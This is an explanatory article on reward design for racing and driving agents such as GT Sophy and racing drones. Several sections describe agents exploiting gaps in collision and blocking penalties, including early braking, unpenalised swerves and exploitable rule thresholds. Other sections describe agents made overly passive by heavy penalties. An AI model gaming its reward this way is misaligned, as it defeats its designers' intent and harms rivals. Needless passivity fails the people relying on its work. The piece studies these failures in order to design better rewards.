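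Retaliation also left participants with fewer chances to bully, because the car took the bridge in the next round. This may exaggerate the difference in the total number of bullying rounds. It matters less when comparing people who bullied once with those who bullied again, because most had further chances later.

The game involved no physical danger, and each participant met the same car 20 times. In ordinary traffic, two drivers may never meet again, so a driver who pushes in would have little reason to fear later retaliation. Racing drivers do meet repeatedly, but the stewards could penalise an agent that deliberately held up a rival in revenge.

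## How can an agent block or bump without being penalised?

An agent can profit from pushing even a rival that does not give way, if the penalty doesn't detect the push. Sony AI repeatedly ran into such loopholes in 2021, when it tried to penalise GT Sophy only for collisions the agent caused.

### The search for a test of blame

Sony AI had too few labelled collisions to train a program that assigns blame, so it wrote rules by hand. Wurman and colleagues found that these rules led to overly aggressive driving, even as the team modelled blame more closely. Neither Sony AI nor Wurman and colleagues describe the individual rules or the loopholes that the agents found in them. Sony AI published videos of an agent that blocks aggressively and shoves opponents aside, but it did not say which rule that agent was trained with.

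A better model of blame can produce worse driving, because training changes the collisions that the model is applied to. Suppose a rule matches the stewards' decisions on 95 out of 100 recorded collisions, and the five it gets wrong are all sideways nudges at the exit of a corner. An agent trained with this rule loses reward for every other kind of collision and learns to avoid them. It loses nothing for the nudges and gains track position from them. By the end of training, most of the collisions it causes could be these nudges, and the rule would then be wrong about most collisions despite its 95 per cent accuracy on the recorded ones.

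If a rule wrongly blames the agent for some kind of collision, the agent learns to avoid situations where it could happen. This makes the agent more timid in those situations, but no gentler where the rule is too lenient.

Even a rule that always assigned fault correctly would leave some contact unpenalised. When a rival turns in too early, a driver with a right to the space can often still prevent a crash by backing out. A penalty for any collision gives the agent a reason to back out, but under a perfect fault test its only reason is the time it would lose in a crash. Test drivers could well judge an agent too aggressive if it never makes allowances for rivals. Wurman and colleagues do not separate this effect from the loopholes.

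### Gaps in the published formulas

Wurman and colleagues did publish the penalties they finally used, so we can work out what the two fault-based ones would miss on their own. The cases below follow from the formulas and are not reports of anything GT Sophy did.

An agent ahead of a rival can brake for a corner much earlier than the rival could expect, so that the rival runs into the back of it. The agent incurs neither fault-based penalty, since both are zero for any car that a rival hits from behind, but a steward who saw it brake for no reason might well blame it. If the rival is a copy of the agent, the rival incurs the rear-end penalty.

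The passing reward can make this worthwhile. If the rival starts 10 metres behind, spins after the contact and ends up 20 metres behind, the agent gains 10 points before weighting, minus the progress it lost by braking.

If the two cars are side by side on a straight and the agent is slightly ahead, it can steer into the rival and push it off the track. The rear-end penalty is again zero because the rival is behind. At Sarthe, the unsporting-collision penalty should treat this as a sideswipe, but the other two tracks had no such penalty.

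If the rival's nose is in front instead, the rear-end penalty applies but is very small, because two cars pushing against each other move at almost the same velocity. Before weighting, one second of pushing at a relative speed of 0.5 metres per second adds up to a penalty of 2.5, while a single interval of contact at a relative speed of 20 km/h adds 30.9.

An agent can block a rival without touching it. For example, suppose a faster rival 8 metres behind the agent pulls out to pass. If the agent lets the rival through and ends up 12 metres behind it, the agent loses 20 points of passing reward before weighting. If the agent swerves across and the rival has to brake, dropping back to 18 metres, the agent gains 10 points. Swerving is therefore worth 30 points more than letting the rival pass, and all the collision penalties are zero because the cars never touched.

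The table gives the penalties for one interval, before weighting.

| What the agent does | Rear-end | Unsporting-collision (Sarthe only) | Any-collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brakes early, and a rival hits it from behind | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Leans on a rival slightly behind it, on a straight | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Leans on a rival slightly ahead of it, on a straight | −0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Swerves in front of a rival, which brakes in time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

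### What a penalty for every contact adds

The any-collision penalty applies to the first three manoeuvres regardless of who braked early or whose car was in front, so the agent cannot escape it by arranging the contact to make the rival appear at fault. Sony AI credits this penalty with preventing loopholes.

An experiment by Wurman and colleagues supports that view. They trained versions of GT Sophy without the any-collision penalty and raced them at Sarthe, four against four, against copies of the October agent. These versions drove notably more aggressively than the standard one, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The published results include a count of questionable collisions but no descriptions of them, so they cannot confirm the particular gaps derived above.

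The any-collision penalty was small, however, so a brief touch can still pay if it wins enough track position.

The swerve itself is still not penalised. The any-collision penalty discourages it only through the risk of contact. An agent that trains against rivals that sometimes brake too late will crash after some swerves, so it has a reason to leave more room, but an agent whose training opponents always brake in time does not. Wurman and colleagues intended the passing reward to encourage defence, and they list blocking among the skills that GT Sophy learned. Nothing in the reward separates a fair block from one that a steward would punish.

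The 2025 version of the reward has the same limit. Both car-collision penalties that Ma and colleagues list require contact, and no other term covers blocking. Ma and colleagues also do not specify the fault test, so outsiders cannot check it for gaps like those described here.

### Exact rules for blocking

Another approach is to write the blocking rule in terms that a program can check. *ARGOS* (2024), a system for overtaking in head-to-head races, limits how many times a defender may block during one overtake. The paper's reason is that a car allowed unlimited blocks would keep the lead from start to finish.

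*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) formalises two rules from human racing. It counts a defender as blocking when it is ahead of the attacker and the cars' centres are no more than one car width apart across the track. One of the rules, the one-motion rule, lets the defender move across to block once. The defender breaks this rule if, over four successive moments, it is not blocking at the first, blocking at the second, not blocking at the third and blocking again at the fourth.

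The enough-space rule protects an attacker that has a clear path along the edge of the track. It applies if the attacker's centre is within one car width of the edge and the attacker is more than 1.5 metres per second faster than the defender. A defender that then moves across and blocks breaks the rule.

Huang and colleagues tested the rules in simulation from 50 random starting positions on a straight and another 50 in a corner. Their cars do not learn from reward over many races. Each searches for the best plan over the next six seconds, and a violation costs the defender as much as losing about 14 metres of its own progress. The researchers varied which of the cars took the rule into account. These are the results for the one-motion rule on the straight, where a negative lead means that the attacker was still behind at the end:

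| Who took the rule into account | Attacker's average lead | Defender's violation rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither car | −2.10 m | 4% |
| Both cars | 4.27 m | 0% |
| Attacker only | −2.10 m | 94% |
| Defender only | −2.10 m | 0% |

When both cars knew the rule, the attacker typically waited for the first block, moved to the other side and passed, because the defender could not block again. When only the defender knew it, the defender committed no violations and still held the attacker back as well as a defender that ignored the rule. The attacker assumed the defender would block every attempt to pass, so it never made the second move that the rule would have protected. The absence of violations therefore does not show that the attacker had a fair chance to pass.

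The exact condition also differs from the norm it stands for, because it depends on whether the cars overlap rather than on how the defender steers. If the defender mirrors the attacker closely enough to keep overlapping, the program counts one long block, so the defender can weave down the whole straight without a violation. An attacker can also make the defender violate the condition while driving straight, by starting to one side, tucking in behind the defender, pulling out and tucking in again.

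These two gaps are also derived. The cars had little opportunity to find the first one in the experiment, because each could choose only between two lines, one metre to either side of the centre of the track, and made that choice at most three times.

### When an attacker earns room

An exact rule can also state when a defender must make room. Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues wrote one for two-car races in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (August 2025). The attacker gains the right of way when it comes within two car lengths of the defender and is at least half a car width to one side. The defender must then leave one and a half car widths on that side. The attacker is responsible for avoiding a collision throughout the manoeuvre.

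The defender does not have to create room that was not there. What it owes depends on its position at the moment when the attacker came within two car lengths:

room owed = min(1.5 car widths, room available at that moment)

This means that a defender already close to the edge does not have to move away from it. It also gives the defender a reason to move towards the edge just before the attacker reaches the threshold. If the defender has left only 0.4 car widths by then, it has to leave only 0.4 car widths afterwards, and the attacker cannot fit through.

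The regulation measures distance between the centres of the cars. Suppose the cars are 5 metres long, the attacker is closing at 10 metres per second, and the defender moves across when the attacker is 2.1 car lengths behind. The attacker then has about half a second before it hits the defender's bumper. Stewards might consider the move firm defence or a dangerous late block, but it is legal under the regulation.

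Prignoli and colleagues made only the attacker responsible for collisions. They reasoned that if the defender also had to avoid them, the attacker could exploit its caution and force it off the racing line, much as a pushing agent exploits a rival that yields.

The cars plan one second ahead and consider only movements that satisfy the rules. An agent trained with penalties can break a rule to gain track position, but these cars cannot do so if they can find a movement that complies.

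The researchers ran 100 simulations on the layout of the Modena circuit, with a defender that always obeyed the regulation and an attacker that was allowed to drive faster. An attacker that ignored the defender's obligations completed 29 per cent of its overtakes, while one that took them into account completed 96 per cent. The attacker that ignored them tended to give up where the racing line crosses from one side of the track to the other, because it wrongly predicted that the defender would follow the line into its path.

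The difference shows how much an attacker gains from knowing that its rival will make room. It cannot show how well the regulation would work against a defender that tries to evade it, because this defender did not try to anticipate the attacker's strategy or exploit the threshold.

### An automatic referee

Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Strategizing at Speed*, had a program judge races between two drones. The drone behind is the attacker and must stay at least 0.35 metres from the defender. An overtake counts once the attacker is 0.75 metres ahead, and the drones then swap roles. A drone loses if it gets too close as attacker, misses a gate, strays more than 2 metres off the track or breaks its speed limit. Otherwise, the winner is the drone that has spent more time in front over a maximum of five laps. The researchers chose time in front partly to stop drones from waiting until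 the last lap to pass.

The distance rule may create another loophole. The referee uses only the drones' positions and velocities, and always holds the attacker responsible for keeping the gap. As with early braking in car racing, a defender could in principle win by slowing down or swerving until the gap fell below 0.35 metres.

The drones in the experiments were not rewarded for winning through a rival's disqualification. Their planning programs optimised a score that rewarded progress, speed relative to the opponent and accurate flying, and penalised only the attacker for getting too close.

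Papuc and colleagues studied how much a drone should reason about its opponent before acting, given that reasoning takes time. They ran 120 simulated races per comparison between planners, and 8 per comparison with real drones. When the simulation paused while the drones computed, a planner that anticipated the opponent's reactions won every simulated race against one that assumed the opponent would keep a constant velocity. When the simulation kept running during computation at the higher speed setting, the first planner lost its advantage because of delays. A learned version that computed its moves about 14 times faster then beat both.

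Drones still collided, even though the referee was automatic and a colliding drone always lost the race. That penalty makes poor prediction a more likely cause than a loophole, and the planner that assumed a constant velocity caused many more collisions than the one that anticipated reactions. All the comparisons used the same rules, so they are not evidence of whether these rules make racing fairer than others would.

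### Staying just inside the line

An exact threshold makes clear what is penalised, but it leaves a loophole wherever it differs from the norm. It also lets an agent learn how far it can go without a penalty. Under the drone rules, an attacker that keeps a gap of 36 centimetres incurs no sanction, while one that lets the gap shrink to 34 centimetres loses the race. If the space near the threshold is valuable, an agent that maximises reward will tend to use it.

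Using that space can sometimes be fair. Sony AI published an interactive plot of the future reward that GT Sophy predicted for different actions while it raced beside an opponent on a straight. Even when a reader drags GT Sophy closer to the opponent, driving straight ahead remains the preferred action. The predicted reward drops sharply only for steering into the other car. Good human drivers also race this closely without touching.

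Track boundaries provide the best evidence of how a learning agent behaves around an exactly defined limit. Gran Turismo Sport counts a car as off course when three or more of its tyres are out of bounds, regardless of who is at fault. Wurman and colleagues penalised GT Sophy for time spent off course. In solo driving at the Lago Maggiore track, agents trained with this penalty stayed within the limits on 98 per cent of laps, compared with 90 per cent for agents trained without it.

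Sarthe's corners were particularly easy to cut, so the team doubled the off-course penalty in the first and final chicanes and switched off the passing reward there to stop the agent from earning it by taking a shortcut. In the October race at Sarthe, both GT Sophy and the human drivers still received several small penalties for exceeding the limits, especially in the final chicane.

The exact rule made violations rarer but didn't eliminate them, and the game could detect those that remained. Blocking is harder to define with an exact rule, because whether a block is fair depends on how much time and room the rival had to respond.

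## Why do heavy penalties make an agent passive?

A penalty for every collision applies even to contact that a rival causes, which an agent cannot always prevent by driving well. The surest way to avoid the penalty is to stay away from other cars, and if the penalty is large enough, staying away earns the most reward.

Sony AI demonstrated this by training an agent with very large collision penalties. When the agent raced against people or the game's built-in drivers, it pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

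Under the reward that GT Sophy later used, an agent would lose fairly little by pulling over to let rivals pass. The passing reward only counts rivals between 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead, so the agent loses about 60 points before weighting if it lets one car through, and about 420 if it lets seven through. If the passing and progress rewards have equal weights, an agent driving at 180 km/h earns 420 points for progress in about eight seconds. It also loses the progress it would have made while waiting. After that, no rival is close enough to hit it or reduce its passing reward. Sony AI does not give the demonstration agent's full reward or the size of its penalties, so this calculation only shows how pulling over can be worthwhile.

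A milder version of the problem appeared at Sarthe, where high speeds and difficult corners made it particularly hard to train agents to avoid collisions. When Wurman and colleagues raised the any-collision penalty there, the agents became very timid. Opponents can exploit this, as people did with the self-driving car that always backed off.

### When avoidance pays

A simple calculation shows when an agent does better to stay away. Suppose it can either race a rival closely or hang back, and hanging back carries no risk of contact. Racing closely earns an average of g more in other rewards, but leads to contact with probability h. If each contact brings a penalty P, the net gain from racing closely is:

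g − hP

Avoidance is the better choice for the agent when P is greater than g/h. The table uses an invented gain of 0.3 and compares an agent that makes contact in 5 per cent of encounters with a more skilful one that makes contact in 1 per cent.

| Penalty for contact | Net gain with 5% risk | Net gain with 1% risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 10 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40 | −1.70 | −0.10 |

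An agent does better to avoid its rivals than to race them once the penalty exceeds a threshold, which is 6 for the less skilful agent and 30 for the more skilful one. A penalty of 10 therefore gives only the less skilful agent a reason to do so.

This helps explain why Sony AI's first agents were timid when penalised for any collision, but later versions raced wheel to wheel under the same kind of penalty. Sony AI attributes the difference to GT Sophy's gains in skill and to better training opponents.

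Opponents matter because an agent's own skill can remove only part of the risk. Suppose rivals' mistakes account for 3 percentage points of the 5 per cent risk and the agent's own mistakes for 2. A fault-based penalty that always assigned blame correctly would apply to only 2 per cent of encounters, so the threshold would be 15. Under an any-collision penalty the threshold is 6, and it would rise only to 10 if the agent eliminated all its own mistakes. It would rise further only if the agent learned to dodge its rivals' mistakes or met rivals that made fewer of them. Sony AI found that training against aggressive opponents made agents avoid other cars.

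A small gain from racing makes an agent passive, just as a large penalty does. When Wurman and colleagues removed the passing reward, GT Sophy became less competitive. If an agent gains almost nothing by passing a rival, even a light penalty can keep it from trying.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes how varying the penalty can produce both cautious and reckless drivers. Its simulated cars earn 0.25 for each waypoint they reach and incur this penalty for hitting another vehicle:

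collision penalty = C(1 + 0.1v)

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second. The training program draws C at random between 0 and 1 for each driver and gives it to the policy as an input. In a collision at 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 1 loses as much reward as it gains from eight waypoints, while a driver with C = 0.1 loses less than it gains from one. If C is 0.5 or more, a collision also ends the drive. The researchers wanted a varied population, and describe some drivers as avoiding collisions no matter what and others as largely ignoring them. Several other reward weights vary between drivers, so the collision penalty is probably not the only cause of these differences.

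### How much risk a penalty allows

The same formula gives the risk at which an agent should stop racing closely. With a gain of 0.3 and a penalty of 6, it should race closely whenever the probability of contact is below 5 per cent. A designer can therefore check before training whether a penalty implies an acceptable level of risk.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of check to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They considered three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway there, or never leaves its parking space. They then calculated the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked would earn the same reward on average:

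G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for the trip. Suppose staying parked earns 0, a successful trip earns 10 and a crash earns −90. The break-even value of p is then 0.9, so driving earns more on average than staying parked if the car completes more than nine trips for every crash. If each trip is 1 kilometre long, the break-even rate is one crash every 9.5 kilometres, including the half-trip that ends in the crash.

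Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine reward functions. Seven gave a higher total reward for crashing halfway than for staying parked, so driving scored higher than staying parked however often the car crashed. With the other two, staying parked scored higher if the risk of a crash was high enough. But the researchers roughly estimate that even with the stricter of these, driving would score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

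These penalties were far too small for real roads. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cite a rate of about one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States. To require that level of safety on 1-kilometre trips, a reward function would need a crash penalty about 800,000 times as large as the reward for a successful trip. An agent still learning to steer would then score highest by staying parked.

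Penalties may be so small partly because of how researchers choose them. Knox and colleagues learned that, for eight of the publications, researchers had adjusted the reward by hand until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. Researchers who work this way will tend to reject any penalty that stops a poor driver from moving, even if a better driver could cope with it.

Racing needs a different standard of risk because stewards accept some contact. But designers of racing agents face the same difficulty, since a penalty that suits a skilful agent can discourage a beginner from racing at all.

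### Safer but slower drones

Geles and colleagues measured the effect of a stronger penalty in their drone races by varying the coefficient that scales the speed-dependent part of both the proximity penalty and the penalty for hitting another drone. For each value, they tested four saved versions of their agent in simulated races between four identical drones. They recorded lap time and race completion, which is the share of the 21 gates in a three-lap race that a drone passed before crashing or finishing.

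Raising the coefficient made the drones fly more safely but more slowly. Geles and colleagues chose 0.01, which kept lap times competitive and gave an average race completion of more than 89 per cent.

The results show a trade-off between speed and safety, but they don't show that the drones stopped competing. Slower laps could mean the drones left more room, took safer lines through gates or gave way more often. Counts of overtakes and yielding would help separate these possibilities, but the test did not include them.

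The coefficient also controls only part of what a drone loses in a crash. At 20 metres per second, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase the collision penalty from 1.2 to 3. But if the crash ends the episode, the drone also loses its future progress reward. That reward is worth about 27 points at the same speed with the discount factor of 0.985 that Geles and colleagues used, far more than either penalty.

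A drone that hovered to avoid a crash would lose the same progress, so it has a strong reason to keep moving. This may explain why stronger penalties slowed the drones without stopping them.

The best coefficient depends partly on how the races are scored. Geles and colleagues note that if only first place counts, a faster policy that wins more often may be worth its extra crashes. A scoring system that rewards consistent finishes favours the safer policy.

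### When competing earns nothing

A reward function can make passivity the best policy even with moderate penalties, if it gives the agent no reason to do anything else. *DriveMind* (2025) compares a new method for training self-driving cars with several earlier reward designs. One of these designs penalised the car for unsafe behaviour but did not reward progress, and the car learned to drive at speeds close to zero. This is optimal under such a reward, because a car that barely moves avoids most penalties and loses no reward by failing to arrive. Under another design the car did drive, but often too cautiously, because large safety penalties dominated the reward.

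An older experiment with a survival game shows the same effect in competition. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) trained agents in a closed room where they could hit each other with a short-range weapon and collect items that restored health. A circular safe zone gradually shrank to nothing, and agents outside it took damage. In the simplest versions, two agents played against each other.

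In one version, each agent received 1 point for every step it survived, and the episode continued until both were dead. The agents did not seek each other out, but they almost always attacked when an opponent came within range.

Fanti then changed the rules so that a dead agent received −1 and the episode ended as soon as only one agent was left. Killing the opponent now also stopped the winner from earning more points. Kills almost vanished late in training. The agents kept swinging their weapons when nobody was near, but almost stopped when an opponent came within range. Fanti called them "pacifist" agents.

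The peaceful behaviour did not require a penalty for attacking. Under the new rules, two agents that left each other alone could both keep collecting points, so they had a reason not to fight.

Fanti also tried a version with 100 points for a kill and a 100-point penalty for dying. Kills increased slowly during training but remained close to zero. Fanti's explanation is that an agent could earn more by surviving than by fighting early, because a kill still ended the episode.

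With a discount factor of 0.99, surviving forever at 1 point per step would be worth only 100 points, the same as a kill. A certain kill would therefore be at least as good as waiting. But if an agent were equally likely to kill or be killed, the rewards for the fight would average zero, and keeping away would be much better.

In games between teams of two, agents also learned to spread out across the room, sometimes leaving the safe zone. Fanti suggests they had learned that standing near other agents was dangerous, since an attack did much more damage than leaving the zone. In three of the four team versions, the agents' rewards fell significantly later in training as this behaviour developed. Keeping away may have protected the agents from attack in the short term, but it doesn't seem to have been the best policy over a whole episode.

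### Stopping before learning to drive

An agent can also become passive even when active driving would earn more reward, because it never learns to drive well enough to discover this. Cornelisse and colleagues describe how this can happen in self-play. They trained simulated cars on nine-second scenes from recorded traffic, and each car had to reach the place where a human driver had ended up. A car received 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. It could continue after a collision and be penalised again.

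At the start of training, the cars act at random and are much more likely to hit something than to reach their goals. Suppose a random driver reaches its goal in 5 per cent of scenes and incurs one penalty in 60 per cent of them. Its average reward is 0.05 − 0.45 = −0.4, while a car that stays still earns 0.

The training program also learns to estimate future reward, and early penalties can make this estimate too pessimistic. Actions that often lead to penalties, such as accelerating hard, then become less likely. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a car can freeze because it has learned to stay on the road but not to head for its goal. They give this as advice for future experiments and do not report how often it happened.

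The penalties do not make freezing the best policy. A car that collides once and still reaches its goal earns 0.25, which is more than the zero it would earn by freezing. After training, cars that had to travel more than 2 metres reached their goals 99.4 per cent of the time. They collided in 0.5 per cent of cases and drove off the road in 0.6 per cent. If each incident brought one penalty, their average reward was about 0.99.

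Cornelisse and colleagues recommend making sure that cars get enough positive rewards early in training and explore enough to find them. Their training program encouraged exploration with a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied.

Another option is to remove a car from the scene when it collides, without penalizing it. Crashing and standing still then both earn 0, so early crashes do not make standing still look better. Once a car reaches its goal by accident, training can reinforce the actions that got it there. However, cars that crash early may rarely experience the situations that come later in a scene.

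To make exploration easier, Geles and colleagues introduced opponents in stages. At first, a learning drone could neither see its opponents nor collide with them, and the gates were twice their normal size. The drone could therefore learn to fly fast before opponents posed any danger. The researchers do not report what happened without these stages, so their results cannot show how much the staging helped.

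Knox and colleagues suggest introducing the penalty gradually, in answer to the objection that a realistic collision penalty would leave a learning car stuck in a policy of not moving. The designer would set the final penalty according to the acceptable risk, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it as the agent improved.

The illustrative threshold shows why this could work. With a gain of 0.3, a beginner that makes contact in half of its encounters does better avoiding rivals if the penalty is above 0.6. Once it makes contact in only 1 per cent of encounters, the threshold is 30. A penalty of 10 from the start would teach the beginner to keep away, so it would get little of the practice it needs to become safer. If the penalty started below 0.6 and rose to 10 as the agent improved, the agent could keep practising. Knox and colleagues propose this method but do not test it.

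Training can also get stuck for reasons that have little to do with collisions. *CaRL* (2025) reports an experiment with a driving reward that included separate terms for a car's speed, position and orientation. When each training update used a large batch of experience, the car learned to stand still on many routes, where it scored well for position and orientation but did not earn the reward for speed.

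With the same reward, some cars also learned to wait at green traffic lights. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but by the end of training they still approached green lights unusually slowly, presumably to arrive after the light had turned red. If waiting at a red light is an easy way to collect reward, the slow approach may be a loophole that more exploration would not remove. *CaRL* replaces the detailed reward with a simpler one that gives the car fewer hints about how to drive.

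A designer can check whether passivity is optimal under a reward function by calculating the total reward a competent and fair driver would receive, including penalties for contact. If the fair driver would receive more than the passive agent, training has failed to find a better policy, and more exploration or lighter penalties at the start may help. If it would receive less, even perfect training would produce a passive agent, so the designer has to change the reward or the training opponents.

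Sony AI has not published this comparison for its timid agents. The penalties in its demonstration were very large, so pulling over may well have been optimal. The early test agents are harder to classify because the team improved their skill, training opponents and reward before the agents became less timid.

### Freezing without a penalty

Robots can become passive in crowds even without penalty training, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition: once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planning program classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

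One reason an agent becomes passive is that it is too cautious about where people might go. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a planner may reserve a large area for each person's possible movements. In a dense crowd, these areas together can block every route.

To fully solve the problem, the planner needs a model of how people and the robot cooperate to avoid each other, as well as more accurate predictions of each person's path. Pedestrians often make room when someone walks towards them, so a gap may open only after the robot starts to move. A planner that treats everyone's path as fixed cannot account for this.

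Overcaution can begin well before a robot stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites an experiment in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. In another experiment, the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. The paper gives a self-driving car creeping across an intersection as a milder example of the same problem.

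Reducing a collision penalty would not fix a planner that finds no safe path, because the fault is in its predictions. A learning agent could develop a similar fault if its training opponents never made room for it. It would then have no reason to try for gaps that a more cooperative rival would open.

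## Why do the failures appear mainly against unfamiliar opponents?

Training can correct only the mistakes that affect an agent's reward during training. A habit that was harmless in training can become a serious mistake against an unfamiliar opponent, one that behaves differently from every training opponent. Such an opponent may brake earlier than the training opponents did, stay put where they moved over, or pass on the other side. GT Sophy and the racing drones could not learn from a collision during a race because their policies were fixed when they competed.

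### Situations that training never reaches

Training maximises an agent's average discounted reward. For their racing drones, Geles and colleagues define this average over the races that a drone's policy produces together with the policies of its training opponents. A situation that never occurs in those races does not affect the average. The agent's neural network will still output an action if the situation arises later, but no reward or penalty has shaped that output.

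Suppose an agent loses 20 points for running into the back of a rival, and leaving enough room to prevent this loses it 0.1 points per corner in position. If the training opponents brake early in one corner out of 100, the agent loses an average of 0.2 points per corner by following closely, so leaving room is better. If they never brake early, the agent loses nothing by following closely and learns to do it.

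Wurman and colleagues gave early braking as their main example of why training against copies prepared the agent poorly for racing people. Braking even a fraction of a second earlier than the agent expects can cause a collision. Suppose an agent is 5 metres behind a human's car as they approach a corner at the same speed, and both cars slow down by 20 metres per second every second once they brake. If the human brakes 0.2 seconds before the agent, the human's car is 4 metres per second slower while both are braking, and the agent hits it within about one and a half seconds.

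Quick reactions would help but would not remove the danger, because GT Sophy's car cannot brake harder than a human's. The agent has to leave room before the human brakes, so it must have learned that the human might brake early.

The same gap in experience can make an agent less competitive. Wurman and colleagues describe an "exposure problem", in which an agent can practise some skills only if its opponents happen to cooperate. To learn a slingshot pass, for example, a car must follow closely behind another on a long straight, where the car in front reduces its air resistance. This may happen a few times in a race or not at all. If the opponent in training always drives on the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left.

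Missing experience does not always make an agent less fair. GT Sophy never practised against opponents with a limited view, so it never learned to take advantage of human drivers' blind spots.

### Habits that strangers do not share

Agents that train together can avoid collisions through habits that work only among themselves. For example, two cars that meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Two groups of agents that train separately may settle on different sides. Neither group then crashes in training, but agents from different groups collide when they meet. More practice within each group would only strengthen its habit.

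*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, for example, trained simulated cars by self-play on a map of Tartu in Estonia, then set up 63 encounters in which one car approached on a main road and another on a side road. The cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed.

The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of encounters the car on the main road gave way, although it had priority under the traffic rules. When the researchers hid the line that marks where the side-road car must yield, the outcome changed in only one encounter, so the cars had learned to settle who goes first without using the priority rule that people use.

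A human on the main road would usually expect the other car to wait. If the self-play car has learned that main-road traffic often lets it through, both may keep going. The researchers did not test this with people. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on making self-play drivers more human-like, also warns that drivers that maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with humans.

### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

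In racing, as Wurman and colleagues point out, one driver's poor choice can earn the other driver a penalty, whereas a player's mistake in chess or Go does not directly penalise the opponent. This difference removes a guarantee that self-play can otherwise provide.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let u(i, j) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy i and the second uses strategy j. A strategy may involve choosing at random. If each player has a finite number of options, then:

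maxᵢ minⱼ u(i, j) = minⱼ maxᵢ u(i, j) = v

The number v is the value of the game. The equation means that the first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, including one the player has never met. Such a strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0, and a player who chooses each option with probability one third averages 0 against everyone.

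Self-play does not provide this guarantee automatically. An agent that learns only to beat its latest copy may cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. But if training reaches an equilibrium, an unfamiliar opponent's unusual behaviour cannot push the agent's average payoff below v.

Contact between cars breaks the zero-sum condition because both can lose. If two copies of GT Sophy touch, the any-collision penalty applies to each. An equilibrium strategy may then work well only against the opponent it trained with. In the game of chicken with V = 1 and C = 10, an agent that always pushes gets 1 against a rival that always yields, but −10 against an unfamiliar opponent that also pushes. The agent can guarantee itself at least −1 only by always yielding, so the safest strategy against an unknown opponent is a passive one.

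Among the cars trained for Tartu, even a car with a strong reason to avoid collisions was still at risk from a driver with little reason to avoid them. Each car's collision penalty weight was drawn at random. About 19 per cent of pairs would be expected to include a car with a weight below 0.1, but 49 per cent of collisions involved one. If one car had such a low weight, the other car's weight made little difference to the risk of a collision.

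GT Sophy's matches against humans had a fixed total of points. The July and October scores both add up to 156, so one team could gain only what the other lost. But the agents learned from their training reward, which was not zero-sum. Even if they had learned from their finishing positions alone, the two-player guarantee would not apply to a race between eight separate drivers, because a collision between two cars can benefit the other six.

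Geles and colleagues compare this to poker, where equilibrium strategies lose their worst-case guarantee when there are six players instead of two. In *α-RACER*, Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry (2024) likewise consider methods for two-player zero-sum games insufficient for races with more than two cars. They add that a common planning method, in which each driver repeatedly computes its best response to the others, may never reach an equilibrium.

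Kalaria and colleagues built an agent that approximates an equilibrium for the whole race. It won 91 of 99 simulated three-car races against two opponents trained by self-play, although the researchers do not claim to have optimised those opponents. They measured wins, not fair driving.

Self-play can still work without the guarantee, and programs have reached superhuman level in six-player poker too. However, good results against copies are then weaker evidence of how an agent will perform against strangers, so developers have to test that directly.

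### GT Sophy's training opponents

Wurman and colleagues write that at the start of the race at Sarthe, eight copies of GT Sophy might get through the first chicane fairly smoothly, while starts against human drivers were "invariably chaotic", with a fair amount of bumping. GT Sophy had practised starts with eight cars, so the start itself was not new to it.

The comparison does not include collision counts, and the humans may have bumped into each other as well as the agents. It also cannot show whether the failures come from missing experience or incompatible habits. A human who brakes early for the chicane could cause the same pile-up as one who takes an unexpected line through it.

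Sony AI tested more directly how the opponents used in training affect an agent. It trained five agents from scratch against each of three sets of opponents. The agents then raced at Sarthe in teams of four against four copies of the October GT Sophy. For each agent, the researchers averaged two results over ten seven-lap races: the team score, where 19.5 points is a tie, and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that might earn a penalty.

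The five agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers earned middling scores and caused many collisions. Sony AI explains that the built-in drivers behaved too similarly to prepare the agents for other opponents. Those drivers were also relatively slow, so the agents would have had little practice beside a car as fast as GT Sophy.

Another five agents trained against earlier agents that were prone to causing accidents. The five learned to keep away from other cars and were not very competitive. Sony AI calls this "learned helplessness". Avoidance may have been sensible in training, where being close to an opponent often led to a crash. It became a failure against the October agents, which were much safer to race closely.

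The last five agents trained against built-in drivers and relatively well-behaved earlier agents, a mixture the team had selected by hand and had also used to train the October GT Sophy. These five did best on both measures.

This experiment is good evidence that training opponents affect both aggression and timidity, but weaker evidence that the failures appear mainly against unfamiliar opponents. The October agents had trained with the same mixture as the best group, so they probably drove more like that group's training opponents than like those of the other two groups. Sony AI also does not report how each group performed against its own training opponents, so the agents that trained with the built-in drivers might have caused many collisions with those drivers too.

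### Drones that crash into their own copies

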